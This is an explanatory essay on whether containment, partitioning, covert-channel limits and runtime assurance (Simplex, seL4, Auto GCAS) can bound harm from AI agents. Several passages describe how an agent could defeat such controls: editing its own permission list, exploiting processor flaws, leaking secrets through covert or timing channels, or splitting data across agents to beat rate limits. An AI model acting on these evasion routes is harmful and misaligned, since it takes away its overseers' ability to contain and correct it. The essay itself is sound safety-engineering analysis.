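# Can Containment Bound the Harm from AI Agents Whose Failure Modes Are Unknown?

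## What does a containment argument claim?

A containment argument is an argument that a component's surroundings keep the harm from it within a stated limit, however the component behaves. A familiar physical example is the containment building that encloses a nuclear reactor. It limits the release of radioactive material whether a burst pipe, a stuck valve or an operator's mistake started the accident. Computer engineers reason in a similar way about software that they cannot fully check. They partition a shared computer so that a fault in one program cannot disturb the others, use several different monitors on one component, or have a simple, verified controller take over from a complex one before the system becomes unsafe.

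AI agents are a hard case for this kind of reasoning. An agent is an AI model connected to tools through which it acts on files, networks, accounts or machines. Its behaviour comes from training rather than from a design that someone could read, so nobody can list in advance its failure modes, the particular ways it can depart from what people require of it. A containment argument seems to make that list unnecessary because it depends instead on the boundary, the set of mechanisms through which every effect of the agent on the outside should pass.

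Engineers can rely on a reactor building because they know what is inside it. Review guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists the energy sources designers must count after a loss of coolant, including the reactor's power, the energy stored in the core and in the metal of the cooling system, and decay heat, which the fuel keeps giving off after shutdown. Engineers use these totals to calculate the pressure and temperature the building must withstand. They also assume an inventory of radioactive material and a leak rate (0.1 percent of the building's volume per day, in the guidance that accompanied the 1962 siting rules) to calculate the dose people outside would receive.

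A containment argument needs an assumption about how bad the accident gets, but not a theory of how it began. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Criteria to Accommodate Severe Accidents in Containment Design* (1991), the authorities of the early 1960s picked one "surrogate accident", a sudden large break that lets the coolant out, and had containment buildings designed for it rather than wait for long research on severe accidents. At Three Mile Island in 1979, where a valve had stuck open, a building of this kind protected the public.

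But by then, regulators had already stopped treating the containment building as a guarantee. In the late 1960s, reactor designs grew from 500 megawatts to 800 and then 1,000, while operating experience went only up to about 200. Bigger cores give off more decay heat, and vendors did not enlarge the buildings in proportion, so walls as strong as before had to contain more heat. According to an NRC history, a task force reported in October 1967 that a loss of coolant could breach containment if the emergency cooling failed, and after that nobody could regard the building as an "inviolable barrier".

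Nobody can add up the harm that an AI agent with an email account might do the way a reactor designer adds up decay heat and stored energy. A containment argument for an agent therefore has to get its limit on harm from restrictions on what can leave the containment, and those restrictions have to be specified in much more detail than a wall does.

### Faults, failures and risk

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) applies to AI the standard vocabulary of dependability engineering, the field that treats safety, security and reliability together. A *failure* occurs when a system departs from its specified or expected behaviour. The cause of a failure is a *fault*, which may be a broken part or a design mistake. The fault leads to the failure through an *error*, a wrong value or configuration inside the system that may be present for some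 time before it does any damage. For example, a flaw in training (the fault) might lead an agent to mark a live directory as obsolete in its working notes (the error) and then delete the directory (the failure). A *hazard* is a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm, such as that agent having permission to delete the only copy of something.

*Risk* is the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency. Conventional assurance usually takes the severity as fixed and tries to bound the frequency. For example, it tries to limit catastrophic airliner failures to about one in a billion flying hours. A containment argument instead bounds the severity. If the boundary limits the harm from an agent's failure to at most S, the expected harm from one run is at most S even if the agent fails every time, so nobody has to know how often it fails. How often the boundary itself fails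 still matters, and testing alone cannot show that its failure rate is extremely low.

Engineers have three broad strategies against failure. They can keep faults out of the system, as they do with flight software, but this requires a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning at present. They can also tolerate faults by detecting and correcting errors before they turn into failures, but they need well-defined safety requirements to recognise an error. Or they can manage the consequences of failure. A failed train should stop so that staff can take it out of service. If it crashes instead, the railway absorbs the loss and revises its signalling, which is an example of resilience.

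A containment argument is mostly fault tolerance, taken to an extreme. Its author treats every output of the component as a possible error.

### The five premises

Suppose an agent is allowed to edit files in only one folder of a computer and has no network connection. The containment argument is that the worst it can do is ruin the contents of that folder. This conclusion follows only if five premises hold.

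1. *Coverage*: every harmful effect has to cross the boundary. Here the boundary is the operating system's check on file access. Advice that the agent displays on the screen does not pass through that check, and if the user follows bad advice, the harm has gone round the boundary.
2. *Enforcement*: the boundary applies its rule correctly to whatever reaches it. A check that compares the names of files, and ignores where a name leads, will let the agent write through a link in the folder to a file somewhere else.
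3. *Adequacy*: the rule forbids the harm in question. Suppose a scheduled program on the same computer runs any script it finds in the folder. Writing the script is a permitted edit, and the scheduled program then does whatever the script tells it to do.
4. *Independence*: the agent can neither alter the boundary nor cause or exploit failures in several safeguards at once. This premise plainly fails if the list of permitted folders is itself a file in the folder. It fails less visibly if the backups depend on the same access check as the originals, because then one flaw exposes both.
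5. *Recovery*: when the boundary intervenes, the system can still reach a safe state in time. A refusal halfway through a change to twenty files may leave them inconsistent with one another. A snapshot from before the change solves that for files, but there is no snapshot for a vehicle in motion.

Coverage, enforcement and adequacy together establish the limit on harm. Independence keeps those three premises true when the agent does something that could undermine them, and recovery ensures that refusing an action does no damage of its own. The independence premise is often easy to justify for ordinary software, because a buggy spreadsheet program won't search for its own permission list, but an agent might.

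The argument is attractive because no premise requires the agent to have good intentions, or any intentions. But an engineer could carefully satisfy four of the premises and still lose the conclusion because the remaining one fails, as when the scheduled program in the third item defeats a flawless access check.

### Unknown causes and unknown harms

The claim has a simple logical form. Write *o* for everything the agent outputs during a run, B(*o*) for the effect on the outside once the boundary has processed that output, and H for the set of effects that exceed the stated limit. The containment claim is then:

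for every possible *o*, B(*o*) is not in H.

This statement does not refer to the cause of a failure. A flaw in training, a malicious instruction hidden in a document, a hardware fault or a concealed goal can each change which *o* the agent produces, but the claim covers every *o*, so the cause need not be known. "Every" must include outputs unlike any seen before, and outputs that happen to be exactly the ones that would break B.

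Unknown kinds of harm do pose a problem, because H appears in the statement and a person has to write it down. Aviation suggests that even careful engineers make mistakes at this step. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. Investigators have traced the failures to the requirements themselves, or to the hazard analysis and the description of the environment behind them. For example, in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Aviation still misses hazards despite decades of accident data, so anyone writing a rule for a general-purpose agent should expect to miss more.

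A partial remedy is to list what the agent may do and refuse everything else. The boundary then blocks any unforeseen harm that requires an unlisted effect. *Containment Verification* (2026) explains that if the interface through which an agent acts is narrow enough, the agent cannot express an action outside the policy, and that the strength of the guarantee depends on how narrow the interface is. In the example, the agent cannot leak the files by a novel protocol if it has no network access.

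But an allow-list does not prevent harm done through permitted effects. For example, an agent that is allowed to edit a payroll file can enter a false figure. *Containment Verification* therefore excludes truthfulness, deception and persuasion from its guarantee. Each permission that makes the agent more useful also adds effects whose consequences somebody has to think through in advance.

Reactor engineers faced the same difficulty with physical containment. In 1991 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned that a building "cleverly and narrowly designed" for a precise set of accidents might not cope with the unexpected. It proposed designing for eight kinds of challenge, including steam explosions and burning hydrogen, in the hope that a building able to withstand all eight would probably withstand one not on the list. That hope is reasonable for walls, because a margin against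 one source of pressure is also a margin against another. It is much less clear that a rule against an agent deleting files gives any margin against the agent misleading a reader.

### Guarding the model or assuring it

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two perspectives on how much to rely on the boundary and how much on the model inside it. From the "dependability" perspective, engineers place as little trust as they can in the AI and surround it with simpler components, or *guards*, that check its behaviour while it runs. From the "trustworthiness" perspective, they try to assure the AI itself, through training, fine-tuning, internal guardrails and examination of the model. A similar division exists in the literature on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*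 (2026) separates control arguments, in which outside restrictions stop a dangerous capability from being used, from intrinsic arguments, in which the model's own behaviour limits the risk.

Projects fall on a spectrum between the two perspectives, depending on how much "credit" they give the AI, meaning how far their safety arguments rely on it behaving well. A pure dependability argument relies on no such credit, but few real systems allow that. A guard that checks whether a drone has left its permitted airspace needs no machine learning, because an ordinary navigation system can tell. But a guard for a self-driving car has to know where the pedestrians are, and the best way to find out is with more AI, so the project has to give that AI some credit too.

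Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) are near the dependability end. In their October 2025 paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, they call on the field to "stop trying to align AI models in pursuit of Safe AI" and to engineer systems that use AI safely. Aligning a model means making its goals and behaviour match what people want, and they consider this intractable for an opaque model. They argue that a large model has a huge number of individually rare defects and that further training will always miss many of them.

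Their longer report uses an example from the safety researcher Phil Koopman to show why this would matter. One system has 100 serious faults, each of which appears once in 100 million uses. Another has 100,000 serious faults, each of which appears once in 100 billion uses. Both fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, the first system's developers have seen all its faults and can repair them, while the second system's developers have seen only 1 percent of theirs. If language models resemble the second system, patching will make the minor failures rarer but hardly reduce the serious ones. The numbers are illustrative, not measured, but the example explains how a model could seem to improve every month without becoming safe enough to leave unguarded.

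They are just as critical of safeguards inside the model. They argue that guardrails that share the model's perception and picture of the world can hardly count as independent of it. Their 2024 paper says that adjusting the model to reduce risk is like having a fox guard a henhouse.

Other safety engineers share part of the complaint. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that safety cases for advanced AI tend to present a system as safe because its developer found nothing wrong with it at deployment. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout their development, and tests are only one step in the argument for their safety. Feakins and colleagues want evidence from the whole life of an AI system, but they do not conclude that work on the model is futile, and they suggest changes to training among other measures.

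The strongest reply to Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 call starts from their own longer report, where they write that guards and internal monitors may prove inadequate for advanced language models. They call guarding infeasible for artificial general intelligence (systems at or above human level across most tasks) and turn to ways of aligning its goals with ours. The shorter paper avoids this conflict by forecasting that such systems are remote. AI has advanced too fast since October 2025 for us to rely much on that forecast.

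The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* that restricting what an AI system can do is most promising for systems that fall short of superintelligence. A far more capable system could follow strategies that people could neither have thought of beforehand nor recognise while it carried them out. Carlsmith concludes that by the time anyone builds such a system, they will probably also need a mature science of its motivations. Of the five premises, coverage and adequacy both require a person to have thought of the relevant routes and harms, which gets harder as the range of things the agent can do grows beyond the person's own.

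This reply has a drawback, which Carlsmith acknowledges in a companion essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations*. Relying on a system's motivations means giving it options that could end in disaster and counting on it to reject them. Nobody can test that both safely and directly. Reactor history offers a rough parallel. Once the containment building could fail, public safety came to depend heavily on the emergency cooling inside it, before anyone had shown that the cooling would work. In 1970 and 1971, experimenters in Idaho then found that about 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the same break that had let the coolant escape. Their test core was only nine inches long, so the result was hardly conclusive about real reactors.

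In practice most people rely on both alignment and containment to some degree. *Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability* (2026) treats alignment and outside control as both necessary, alignment to make unsafe behaviour less likely and control to stop it when it happens. That fits the definition of risk rather well, since alignment reduces the frequency of harm and containment reduces its severity. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its *Risk Report* in February 2026. The report's case on sabotage opens with claims about the models themselves, including an alignment assessment. In another risk document in April, Anthropic gave an overall assessment of alignment and a separate one of monitoring and security.

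A pure dependability argument looks sufficient for the agent with one folder, to me or anyone else who can check the five premises. But when an agent has access to a company's email, code and bank accounts, the adequacy premise is so hard to satisfy that the argument seems bound to rely partly on the model's dispositions.

The disagreement matters most for irreversible harm. Bloomfield and Rushby state that resilience does not directly apply to irreversible failures, because a society cannot learn by doing from them. They also hold that engineers cannot make the most capable systems free of faults, guard them or align them. That leaves few options, and they suggest two. One is to look for mitigation outside the system, such as "coordinated destructive resistance". The other is to use resilience techniques for early warning, so that near misses lead to controls before a system reaches a critical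 stage. Early warning only works if smaller failures come before the large one and someone is in a position to notice them.

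## Can partitioning hold a component that may do anything?

In 1999, most airliners still had a separate computer for each automatic function, such as autopilot, autothrottle and flight management. A fault in one was unlikely to spread, because the computers shared very little and affected each other only by exchanging data, which the receiving function could check before using. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999) explains why manufacturers wanted to give up separate computers and what they would have to put in their place.

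Separate computers were expensive. A large airliner could have 50 processors among its major functions, yet a single faulty one might ground the aircraft because the working processors in other functions couldn't take over. The separation also made aircraft harder to fly. The autothrottle controls thrust and the autopilot controls pitch, but changing either affects the other, so the two systems interfered with each other. Engineers added operating modes to work around the problem, and Rushby links the resulting pilot confusion to fatal crashes.

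A shared computer would remove these obstacles but also give faults new ways to spread. A faulty function could monopolise the processor, overwrite another function's memory or send commands to another function's actuators. The Phobos 1 spacecraft was lost this way, when a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function.

Certification made the problem worse because regulators demand more evidence for software whose failure would do more harm. If a fault in a minor program can make the autopilot fail, the minor program needs as much evidence as the autopilot. Partitioning was supposed to make that extra evidence unnecessary, and people who put AI agents in sandboxes hope for much the same benefit.

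Rushby proposed a "Gold Standard" for partitioning: a shared system should contain faults as effectively as an ideal system in which every partition has its own processor and devices, and dedicated lines carry all messages between partitions. He also gave a version that is easier to test, in which software in one partition must be "unaffected by the software in other partitions". If that holds, a function behaves the same whether or not other functions are present, so its developers can test it with the other partitions empty. The wording of this second version needs some refinement for functions that are meant to exchange data.

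### Partitioning space and time

Partitioning in space relies mostly on memory protection. The processor has at least two modes. In user mode, hardware called the memory management unit (MMU) checks or translates every memory address a program uses, using a table of what the program's partition may reach. Only the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, can change the table, and it uses the same hardware to protect itself. Most processors operate devices by reading and writing special memory addresses, so the table also determines which devices each partition can use.

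Some devices transfer data to and from memory on their own, by *direct memory access* (DMA), and may bypass the MMU. A faulty program could then tell a disk controller to overwrite another partition's memory. Rushby's simple remedy is to cut or hard-wire some of the device's address lines so that it cannot reach memory outside its own partition.

A program that never accesses other programs' memory can still keep them from running by holding the processor. The kernel therefore gives each partition a fixed slot, for example 20 milliseconds in every 100, and sets a timer that takes the processor back if the program does not give it up. The usual example is the avionics standard ARINC 653. Most of the standard defines the calls applications use to request operating system services, so that they can run on different makers' computers. It also specifies the separation the operating system must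 provide. The integrator fixes the schedule in advance, and the computer repeats it throughout the flight.

A time slot protects a partition only if the partition also has the processor at full speed during that slot. If a button press meant for partition B interrupts partition A, A loses time even if the kernel only records the event. Under a fixed schedule, Rushby therefore wants each partition to check its own devices during its own slot. A partition that needs a service from another has to leave a request and collect the reply in a later slot, because if it stopped to wait, a fault in the other partition could block it forever.

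These mechanisms work regardless of why a program misbehaves. The MMU blocks access to a forbidden address whether the address came from a typing mistake, a corrupted pointer or a saboteur, and the timer ends an infinite loop whether it was accidental or deliberate. So the avionics argument already covers arbitrary behaviour inside a partition. If someone put an AI agent in the weather radar's partition, the argument that the agent could not overwrite the autopilot's memory would hardly need to change.

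### Unlisted resources, flawed hardware and permitted messages

The argument covers only resources that somebody has identified as shared, and these are easy to miss. Two functions on separate processors may look independent but depend on the same data bus. A processor that transmits constantly, which engineers call a "babbling idiot", can prevent all the others from using the bus. The standard defence is a guardian, a small component with its own clock and copy of the schedule, which blocks the processor from transmitting at the wrong time.

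Even the guardian may depend on the processor it guards. In one design that Rushby describes, the guardian sets its clock by signals from that processor. If the processor's timing goes wrong, so does the guardian's, and the pair can transmit out of turn for short periods. The guardian cuts off access once it has missed a set number of expected messages.

Flaws in the processor are harder to deal with. Rushby cites a survey of 102 reported bugs in versions of Intel's 80x86 processors up to 1995, and reports that on some processors any program could use certain instructions to halt or hang the whole machine. He had no complete solution, and his best suggestion was to scan each program's machine code and insert checks before dangerous instructions. A buggy program will seldom run such an instruction by accident, but an agent could look one up. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview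 model can turn software flaws that are known but not yet widely patched into working exploits.

Partitioning also does little about harmful messages on permitted routes. The Clementine spacecraft was lost when a software fault sent garbage over a bus and a device interpreted it as a command to fire all the thrusters without limit. Rushby proposes putting such devices under a management partition that checks commands before passing them on. But whoever writes the check has to know which thruster commands are dangerous, which requires knowledge of the spacecraft that memory tables don't contain.

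The same problem arises when one partition sends data to another. The kernel can ensure that the data goes into the right buffer, but the receiver's developers have to verify that their software is safe whatever the buffer contains. That is feasible for a function that reads altitudes. When an agent writes emails, the receiver is a person, and nobody can verify that a person will respond safely to every possible email.

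### Confinement and covert channels

Avionics engineers worry mainly about bad data getting into a partition, but an agent that reads confidential documents could also leak them. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, describes a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson wanted to confine an arbitrary program, so the confinement must again hold however the program behaves. He observed that a program that does its job badly gives the customer wrong results as evidence, while a leak usually leaves no sign.

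Besides files and messages, Lampson identified less obvious routes by which a program could leak data. The program's owner has to receive a bill, for example, and the amount could encode part of the data. A program also affects how fast the computer runs, which other programs can observe. Lampson used the word *covert* only for routes like this last one, which nobody intended to carry information at all. Computer scientists now use "covert channel" more broadly, for any unintended route by which one program can pass information to another in breach of the security policy. The first program does this by changing something the second can observe, such as a stored value or the timing of an event.

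Forbidding a program to call any other program confines it, but Lampson considered this rule quite impractical. Without it, the designers have to find and block every channel, and he doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify them all in a system of even moderate complexity. In the terms of a containment argument, he doubted that anyone could fully establish coverage.

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, found a way to state the goal without listing the channels. One group of users is *noninterfering* with another if nothing the first group does has any effect on what the second group sees. To put this exactly, let *w* be any sequence of commands from all users, and let purge_G(*w*) be the same sequence with the commands of group G deleted. Write out_u(*w*) for what user *u* sees at the end. Then G does not interfere with *u* if:

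out_u(*w*) = out_u(purge_G(*w*)) for every *w*.

If *u* sees the same thing whether or not G acts, then *u* cannot learn anything from G by any route the model includes. But a model that leaves out time, for example, cannot rule out signals that G sends by slowing the computer down.

An agent that interferes with nobody is useless, so a practical policy has to permit some flows and specify their path. Rushby's example is a device that encrypts network messages. The body of each message goes through an encryption unit, but the address has to stay readable, so it goes through a bypass. The policy is that nothing gets from the private side to the network except through those two components. Engineers can prove that the bypass is the only way around the encryption, but that proof doesn't settle what the bypass should let through. The same would be true of a filter on an agent's outgoing email.

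Rushby thought that avionics engineers could largely ignore covert information flow, because it requires a sender and a receiver to cooperate, which an accidental fault is unlikely to cause. More generally, he said that computer security engineers trust no component, while engineers who use partitioning trust the components that are not faulty. For example, two flight functions can take turns using the same scratch memory if each is verified to work whatever the other left there. If the second function were an agent, it might read what the first had left. Agents therefore need the computer security standard, especially when several of them run on one computer.

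### What the seL4 proofs establish

seL4 is a *microkernel*, an operating system core reduced to a few basic services such as memory protection and message passing. In 2013 Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, proved a form of noninterference for the 8,830 lines of C code that implement it, and a computer checked the proof. They assume that all the software running on the kernel is malicious and acting in concert, and that the attacker knows the code and configuration of the entire system. It would be hard to ask for a more pessimistic view of what is inside the partitions.

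An earlier project, which took about 25 person-years, had shown that the C code does only what an abstract specification allows. Murray and colleagues proved noninterference for the specification, which is much simpler than the code, and then showed that the result also holds for the code. This second step needs care because a specification often leaves choices open. If it allows two visible outcomes, the code could choose between them according to a secret, and so leak the secret while still meeting the specification. The team therefore had to rewrite the specification until no such choice was visible to a program, which took about 23 of their project's 51 person-months.

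The work also exposed channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. One arose because the kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so the effect of a partition deleting its own reference could depend on whether another partition still held one. Murray and colleagues closed this channel by requiring the system to keep a spare copy of every reference that crosses between partitions, where no partition can reach it. This partly answers Lampson's doubt. Nobody had to think of the channel in advance, because the proof could not be completed until somebody had dealt with it.

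That advantage applies only to what the model includes. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions. The hardware must work as modelled, about 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) must be correct, about 1,200 lines of startup code must leave the kernel in a proper initial state, and DMA devices must be absent or well behaved. The confidentiality proof also assumes that the hardware model captures every relevant information channel, but the developers write, "We know this not to be the case." The proof covers storage channels inside the kernel, but not timing channels.

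Murray and colleagues describe several of the timing channels. In one, a partition could overrun its slot by calling the kernel just before the slot ended, because the kernel did not respond to the timer until it had finished the call or reached a point where it could pause. One fix is to refuse calls near the end of a slot, which requires a reliable upper limit on how long the kernel can take. Klein, Andronick and colleagues include an analysis of this worst-case time in their account of the seL4 proofs.

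Shared caches are more difficult. A cache keeps recently used data close to the processor, so one program's activity changes how fast the next one runs. Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, works on a missing step in the verification of "time protection", a set of mechanisms meant to eliminate such timing channels. The step is to show that the C code uses only addresses in the right partition, given that the specification does. Time protection also depends on the hardware. Researchers who evaluated x86 and Arm processors found that much of the state inside a processor core had no instruction to clear it, so some timing channels could not be closed.

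Experience with seL4 suggests that both the proof and the list of assumptions deserve to be taken seriously. The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since completing that proof in 2009. Since then, developers have found defects in unverified versions of the kernel, including the multicore version. In the verified versions, they have found small defects in every class of code that the proofs leave out.

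The 2013 information flow proof covered a computer with one processor, no DMA and all device interrupts turned off. The servers that run AI models have many processor cores, and their graphics processors use DMA constantly. Most sandboxes for commercial agents also rely on far larger operating systems, for which nobody has a comparable proof.

### How much a rate limit helps

Lampson mentioned limiting how much a channel can carry as a less demanding alternative for customers who can accept some leakage. If all the channels out of a partition together carry at most C bits per second, then at most C × T bits can leave in T seconds, whatever the program does and however it encodes the data.

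Suppose an agent's only connection is limited to 1 megabit per second. Sending out a 1-terabyte file, about the size of an AI model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, would take about 93 days. Sending out a 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a millisecond.

| Total capacity | 256-bit key | 1-gigabyte customer database | 1-terabyte file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 0.26 milliseconds | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
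| 1 kilobit per second | 0.26 seconds | 93 days | 254 years |
| 10 bits per second | 26 seconds | 25 years | 25,000 years |

The last row is included because, according to Rushby, security engineers typically accepted a timing channel once they had reduced it to less than 10 bits per second. At 10 bits per second, the terabyte would take longer than recorded history to leak, but the key would leak in under half a minute. To prevent the whole key from leaking within a year, the total capacity would have to stay below one bit every 34 hours, and no useful agent could work under that limit.

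A rate limit therefore protects well against bulk theft but hardly at all against the loss of small secrets. It also does little against harmful commands, since an instruction to pay money to the wrong account might be only a thousand bits long. The 93-day figure also depends on the limit applying to all outgoing data combined. Ten agents with a megabit each could divide the file between them and finish in just over nine days, and compression might shorten that further. The delay helps only if somebody notices the transfer and stops it.

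It is better to keep small secrets out of the partition. A separate service can hold a key, for example, and use it on the agent's behalf. The agent may still ask the service to sign or decrypt the wrong thing, but it cannot send the key elsewhere because it never has it.

### Which premises partitioning supports

Partitioning supports coverage and enforcement well for listed resources. The MMU and the schedule mediate a program's access to everything they control, and the seL4 proofs show that a kernel can apply its rules correctly to hostile software. Adequacy remains open because a partition's rules specify which memory, devices and message routes a program may use, but don't cover whether a permitted message is harmful.

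Partitioning only partly satisfies independence. The kernel can protect itself from the programs it runs, but every partition relies on the same kernel and processor, so a single flaw in either could compromise them all. Rushby notes that partitioning was never meant to protect against processor failure, which aircraft handle with replicated hardware. He also did not expect engineers to guard against a badly designed kernel by running several different ones; in his view, the core mechanisms "simply have to be correct".

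Recovery needs help from outside the partition. A program may be halfway through changing a resource that others need when the timer takes the processor away from it. The kernel can seize the resource, but that may help little if its contents are inconsistent. This is another reason Rushby puts shared devices under management partitions, which must ensure that one client's behaviour cannot affect the service another receives.

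Stopping a program also leaves its own work undone. Aircraft designers plan for this by ensuring that losing one function is not catastrophic while the others still work. A function the aircraft cannot do without needs another controller ready to take over.

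## When does a runtime safety check hold regardless of what it guards?

Partitioning can keep a faulty controller from damaging other components, but the aircraft still needs a working controller. The *Simplex architecture* provides a second controller, simple enough for engineers to verify, and a rule for when it takes over. This is a form of *runtime assurance*, which means checking a component's actions while it operates and overriding them if necessary.

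Simplex began as a way to upgrade industrial software without stopping the plant. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory where a manager blocked a proven improvement because the last attempt to change the control program had shut the process down. The usual protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and follow the majority, but every copy has the same bugs. Majority voting also creates a paradox for upgrades, because a better program on a minority of the computers is outvoted, while a buggy program on the majority brings the system down.

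Sha and colleagues judged a new controller by its effect on the plant. It may send quite different commands from the old one, as long as the plant stays within safe limits. They demonstrated this with an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps moving its base. Audience members could rewrite the control program while it ran and insert any bugs, and Sha and colleagues report that this could improve the control but not degrade it. In a second demonstration with three computers, even a malicious user with full administrator rights on one of them could not degrade the control.

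### How the two controllers share control

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow program but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list but prevent it from adding, deleting or changing items, then check that the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and would be even if a person took its place.

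Controlling a machine is harder, because there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha's answer is that nobody needs to know. It is enough to establish that the simple controller could still keep the system safe after the command. A typical Simplex system repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The unverified controller reads the state of the system, such as its position and speed, and proposes a command.
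2. A verified decision module predicts the state that the command would produce.
3. If the verified fallback controller could keep the system safe from that state, the decision module lets the command through.
4. Otherwise the fallback takes over. Some designs return control as soon as the danger has passed, and others wait for a further condition, such as a person's approval.

A state is *recoverable* if the fallback can keep the system safe from that state onward. Not every permitted state is recoverable. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but no controller can prevent the crash.

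To put this exactly, let A be the set of states that the safety rule allows, and let φ(*t*, *x*) be the state after the fallback has controlled the system for *t* seconds, starting from state *x*. The recoverable set is then:

R = {*x* : φ(*t*, *x*) is in A for every *t* ≥ 0}.

If the fallback takes over anywhere in R, the system stays in R. So the decision module only has to prevent the unverified controller from taking the system out of R. A more capable fallback makes R larger, which gives the unverified controller more room to operate. Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws that were developed for the 747 and had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

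### When a car has to start braking

Suppose that a car is travelling towards a wall at 20 metres per second (m/s), and that its fallback brakes at 5 m/s². Stopping from speed *v* with deceleration *b* takes *v*²/2*b* metres, which is 40 metres here. But if the fallback waited until the wall was 40 metres away, it would sometimes act too late, because the car keeps moving between one check and the next. Suppose the check runs every 0.1 seconds and the unverified controller can accelerate at up to 3 m/s². Before the next check:

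- the car can reach 20 + 3 × 0.1 = 20.3 m/s;
- it can travel 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 2.015 metres;
- it will then need 20.3² / (2 × 5) = 41.209 metres to stop.

The fallback therefore has to take over at about 43.2 metres. More generally, with acceleration limit *a* and an interval τ between checks, the unverified controller may keep control until the next check only if the distance *d* to the wall satisfies:

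*d* ≥ *v*τ + ½*a*τ² + (*v* + *a*τ)² / 2*b*.

Under this rule, a car that starts with enough room to stop never hits the wall. Suppose that at one check the car has room to stop. If it passes the test, it will still have room at the next check, even after full acceleration. If it fails, the fallback brakes at once, and because the car already had room to stop, it will still have room at the next check. The same argument then applies to every later check.

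The proof's only assumption about the controller is that it cannot accelerate the car at more than 3 m/s². The proof therefore holds whether the controller is a careful driver, a random number generator or an AI model trained to hit the wall, because none of them can add more than 0.3 m/s in a tenth of a second. Software often has no such limit on what one step can do, since a single command can delete an entire database, and it may have no safe state equivalent to a stopped car.

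The longer the interval between checks, the more room the car needs:

| Interval between checks | Distance at which the fallback must take over |
|---|---|
| 0.01 seconds | 40.3 metres |
| 0.1 seconds | 43.2 metres |
| 0.5 seconds | 56.6 metres |
| 1 second | 74.4 metres |

A correct fallback is therefore not enough. Sha also wants engineers to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the fallback, and that it runs on time. For example, a runaway controller might use so much processor time that the check ran only every half second. By the next check, a car that had passed the 0.1-second test at 44 metres could be moving too fast to stop. Simplex relies on partitioning to prevent this. In the 1995 design, each subsystem normally has its own memory, and engineers can give the fallback higher processor priority than other programs.

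The guarantee holds for any controller, but it depends on the engineers' model of the car and the road. Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety guarantees derived from a model are invalid if the real system differs significantly from it. Suppose a wet surface reduces braking to 4 m/s². A car that just passes the test at 43.2 metres and then accelerates can hit the wall at about 9 m/s. The engineers could assume braking of 4 m/s² instead, but the fallback would then have to take over at 53.5 metres, even on dry days.

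Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it, perhaps because a reliable controller seldom brings the system close enough to a safety limit for an error in the check's model of the system to matter.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Fighter pilots already fly with a check of this kind. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

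Auto GCAS predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started to recover now, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes over. On the F-16, it always recovers by rolling to wings level and pulling 5 g. The prediction doesn't depend on why the aircraft is diving, so the system works equally well for a pilot who is unconscious, disoriented or distracted.

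The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed the system with Lockheed Martin and NASA. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since it entered service in late 2014. Crashes of controllable aircraft into the ground cause 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, and according to AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98 percent of these. The saves are good evidence that the manoeuvre works, but calculating a failure rate would also require a count of the dives in which the system failed to act. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy's Super Hornet and Growler jets are due to receive the system.

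Auto GCAS's protection has gaps, some of them deliberate. Its designers put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions, and Hobbs and colleagues say this order was critical to the system's acceptance. The system does not act during landing or refuelling, if the aircraft is too slow, or if a subsystem it depends on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false alarm would probably lead pilots to do so. The system also guards only against hitting the ground. AFRL reports that mid-air collisions account for about 24 percent of F-16 losses, and preventing those requires a different system.

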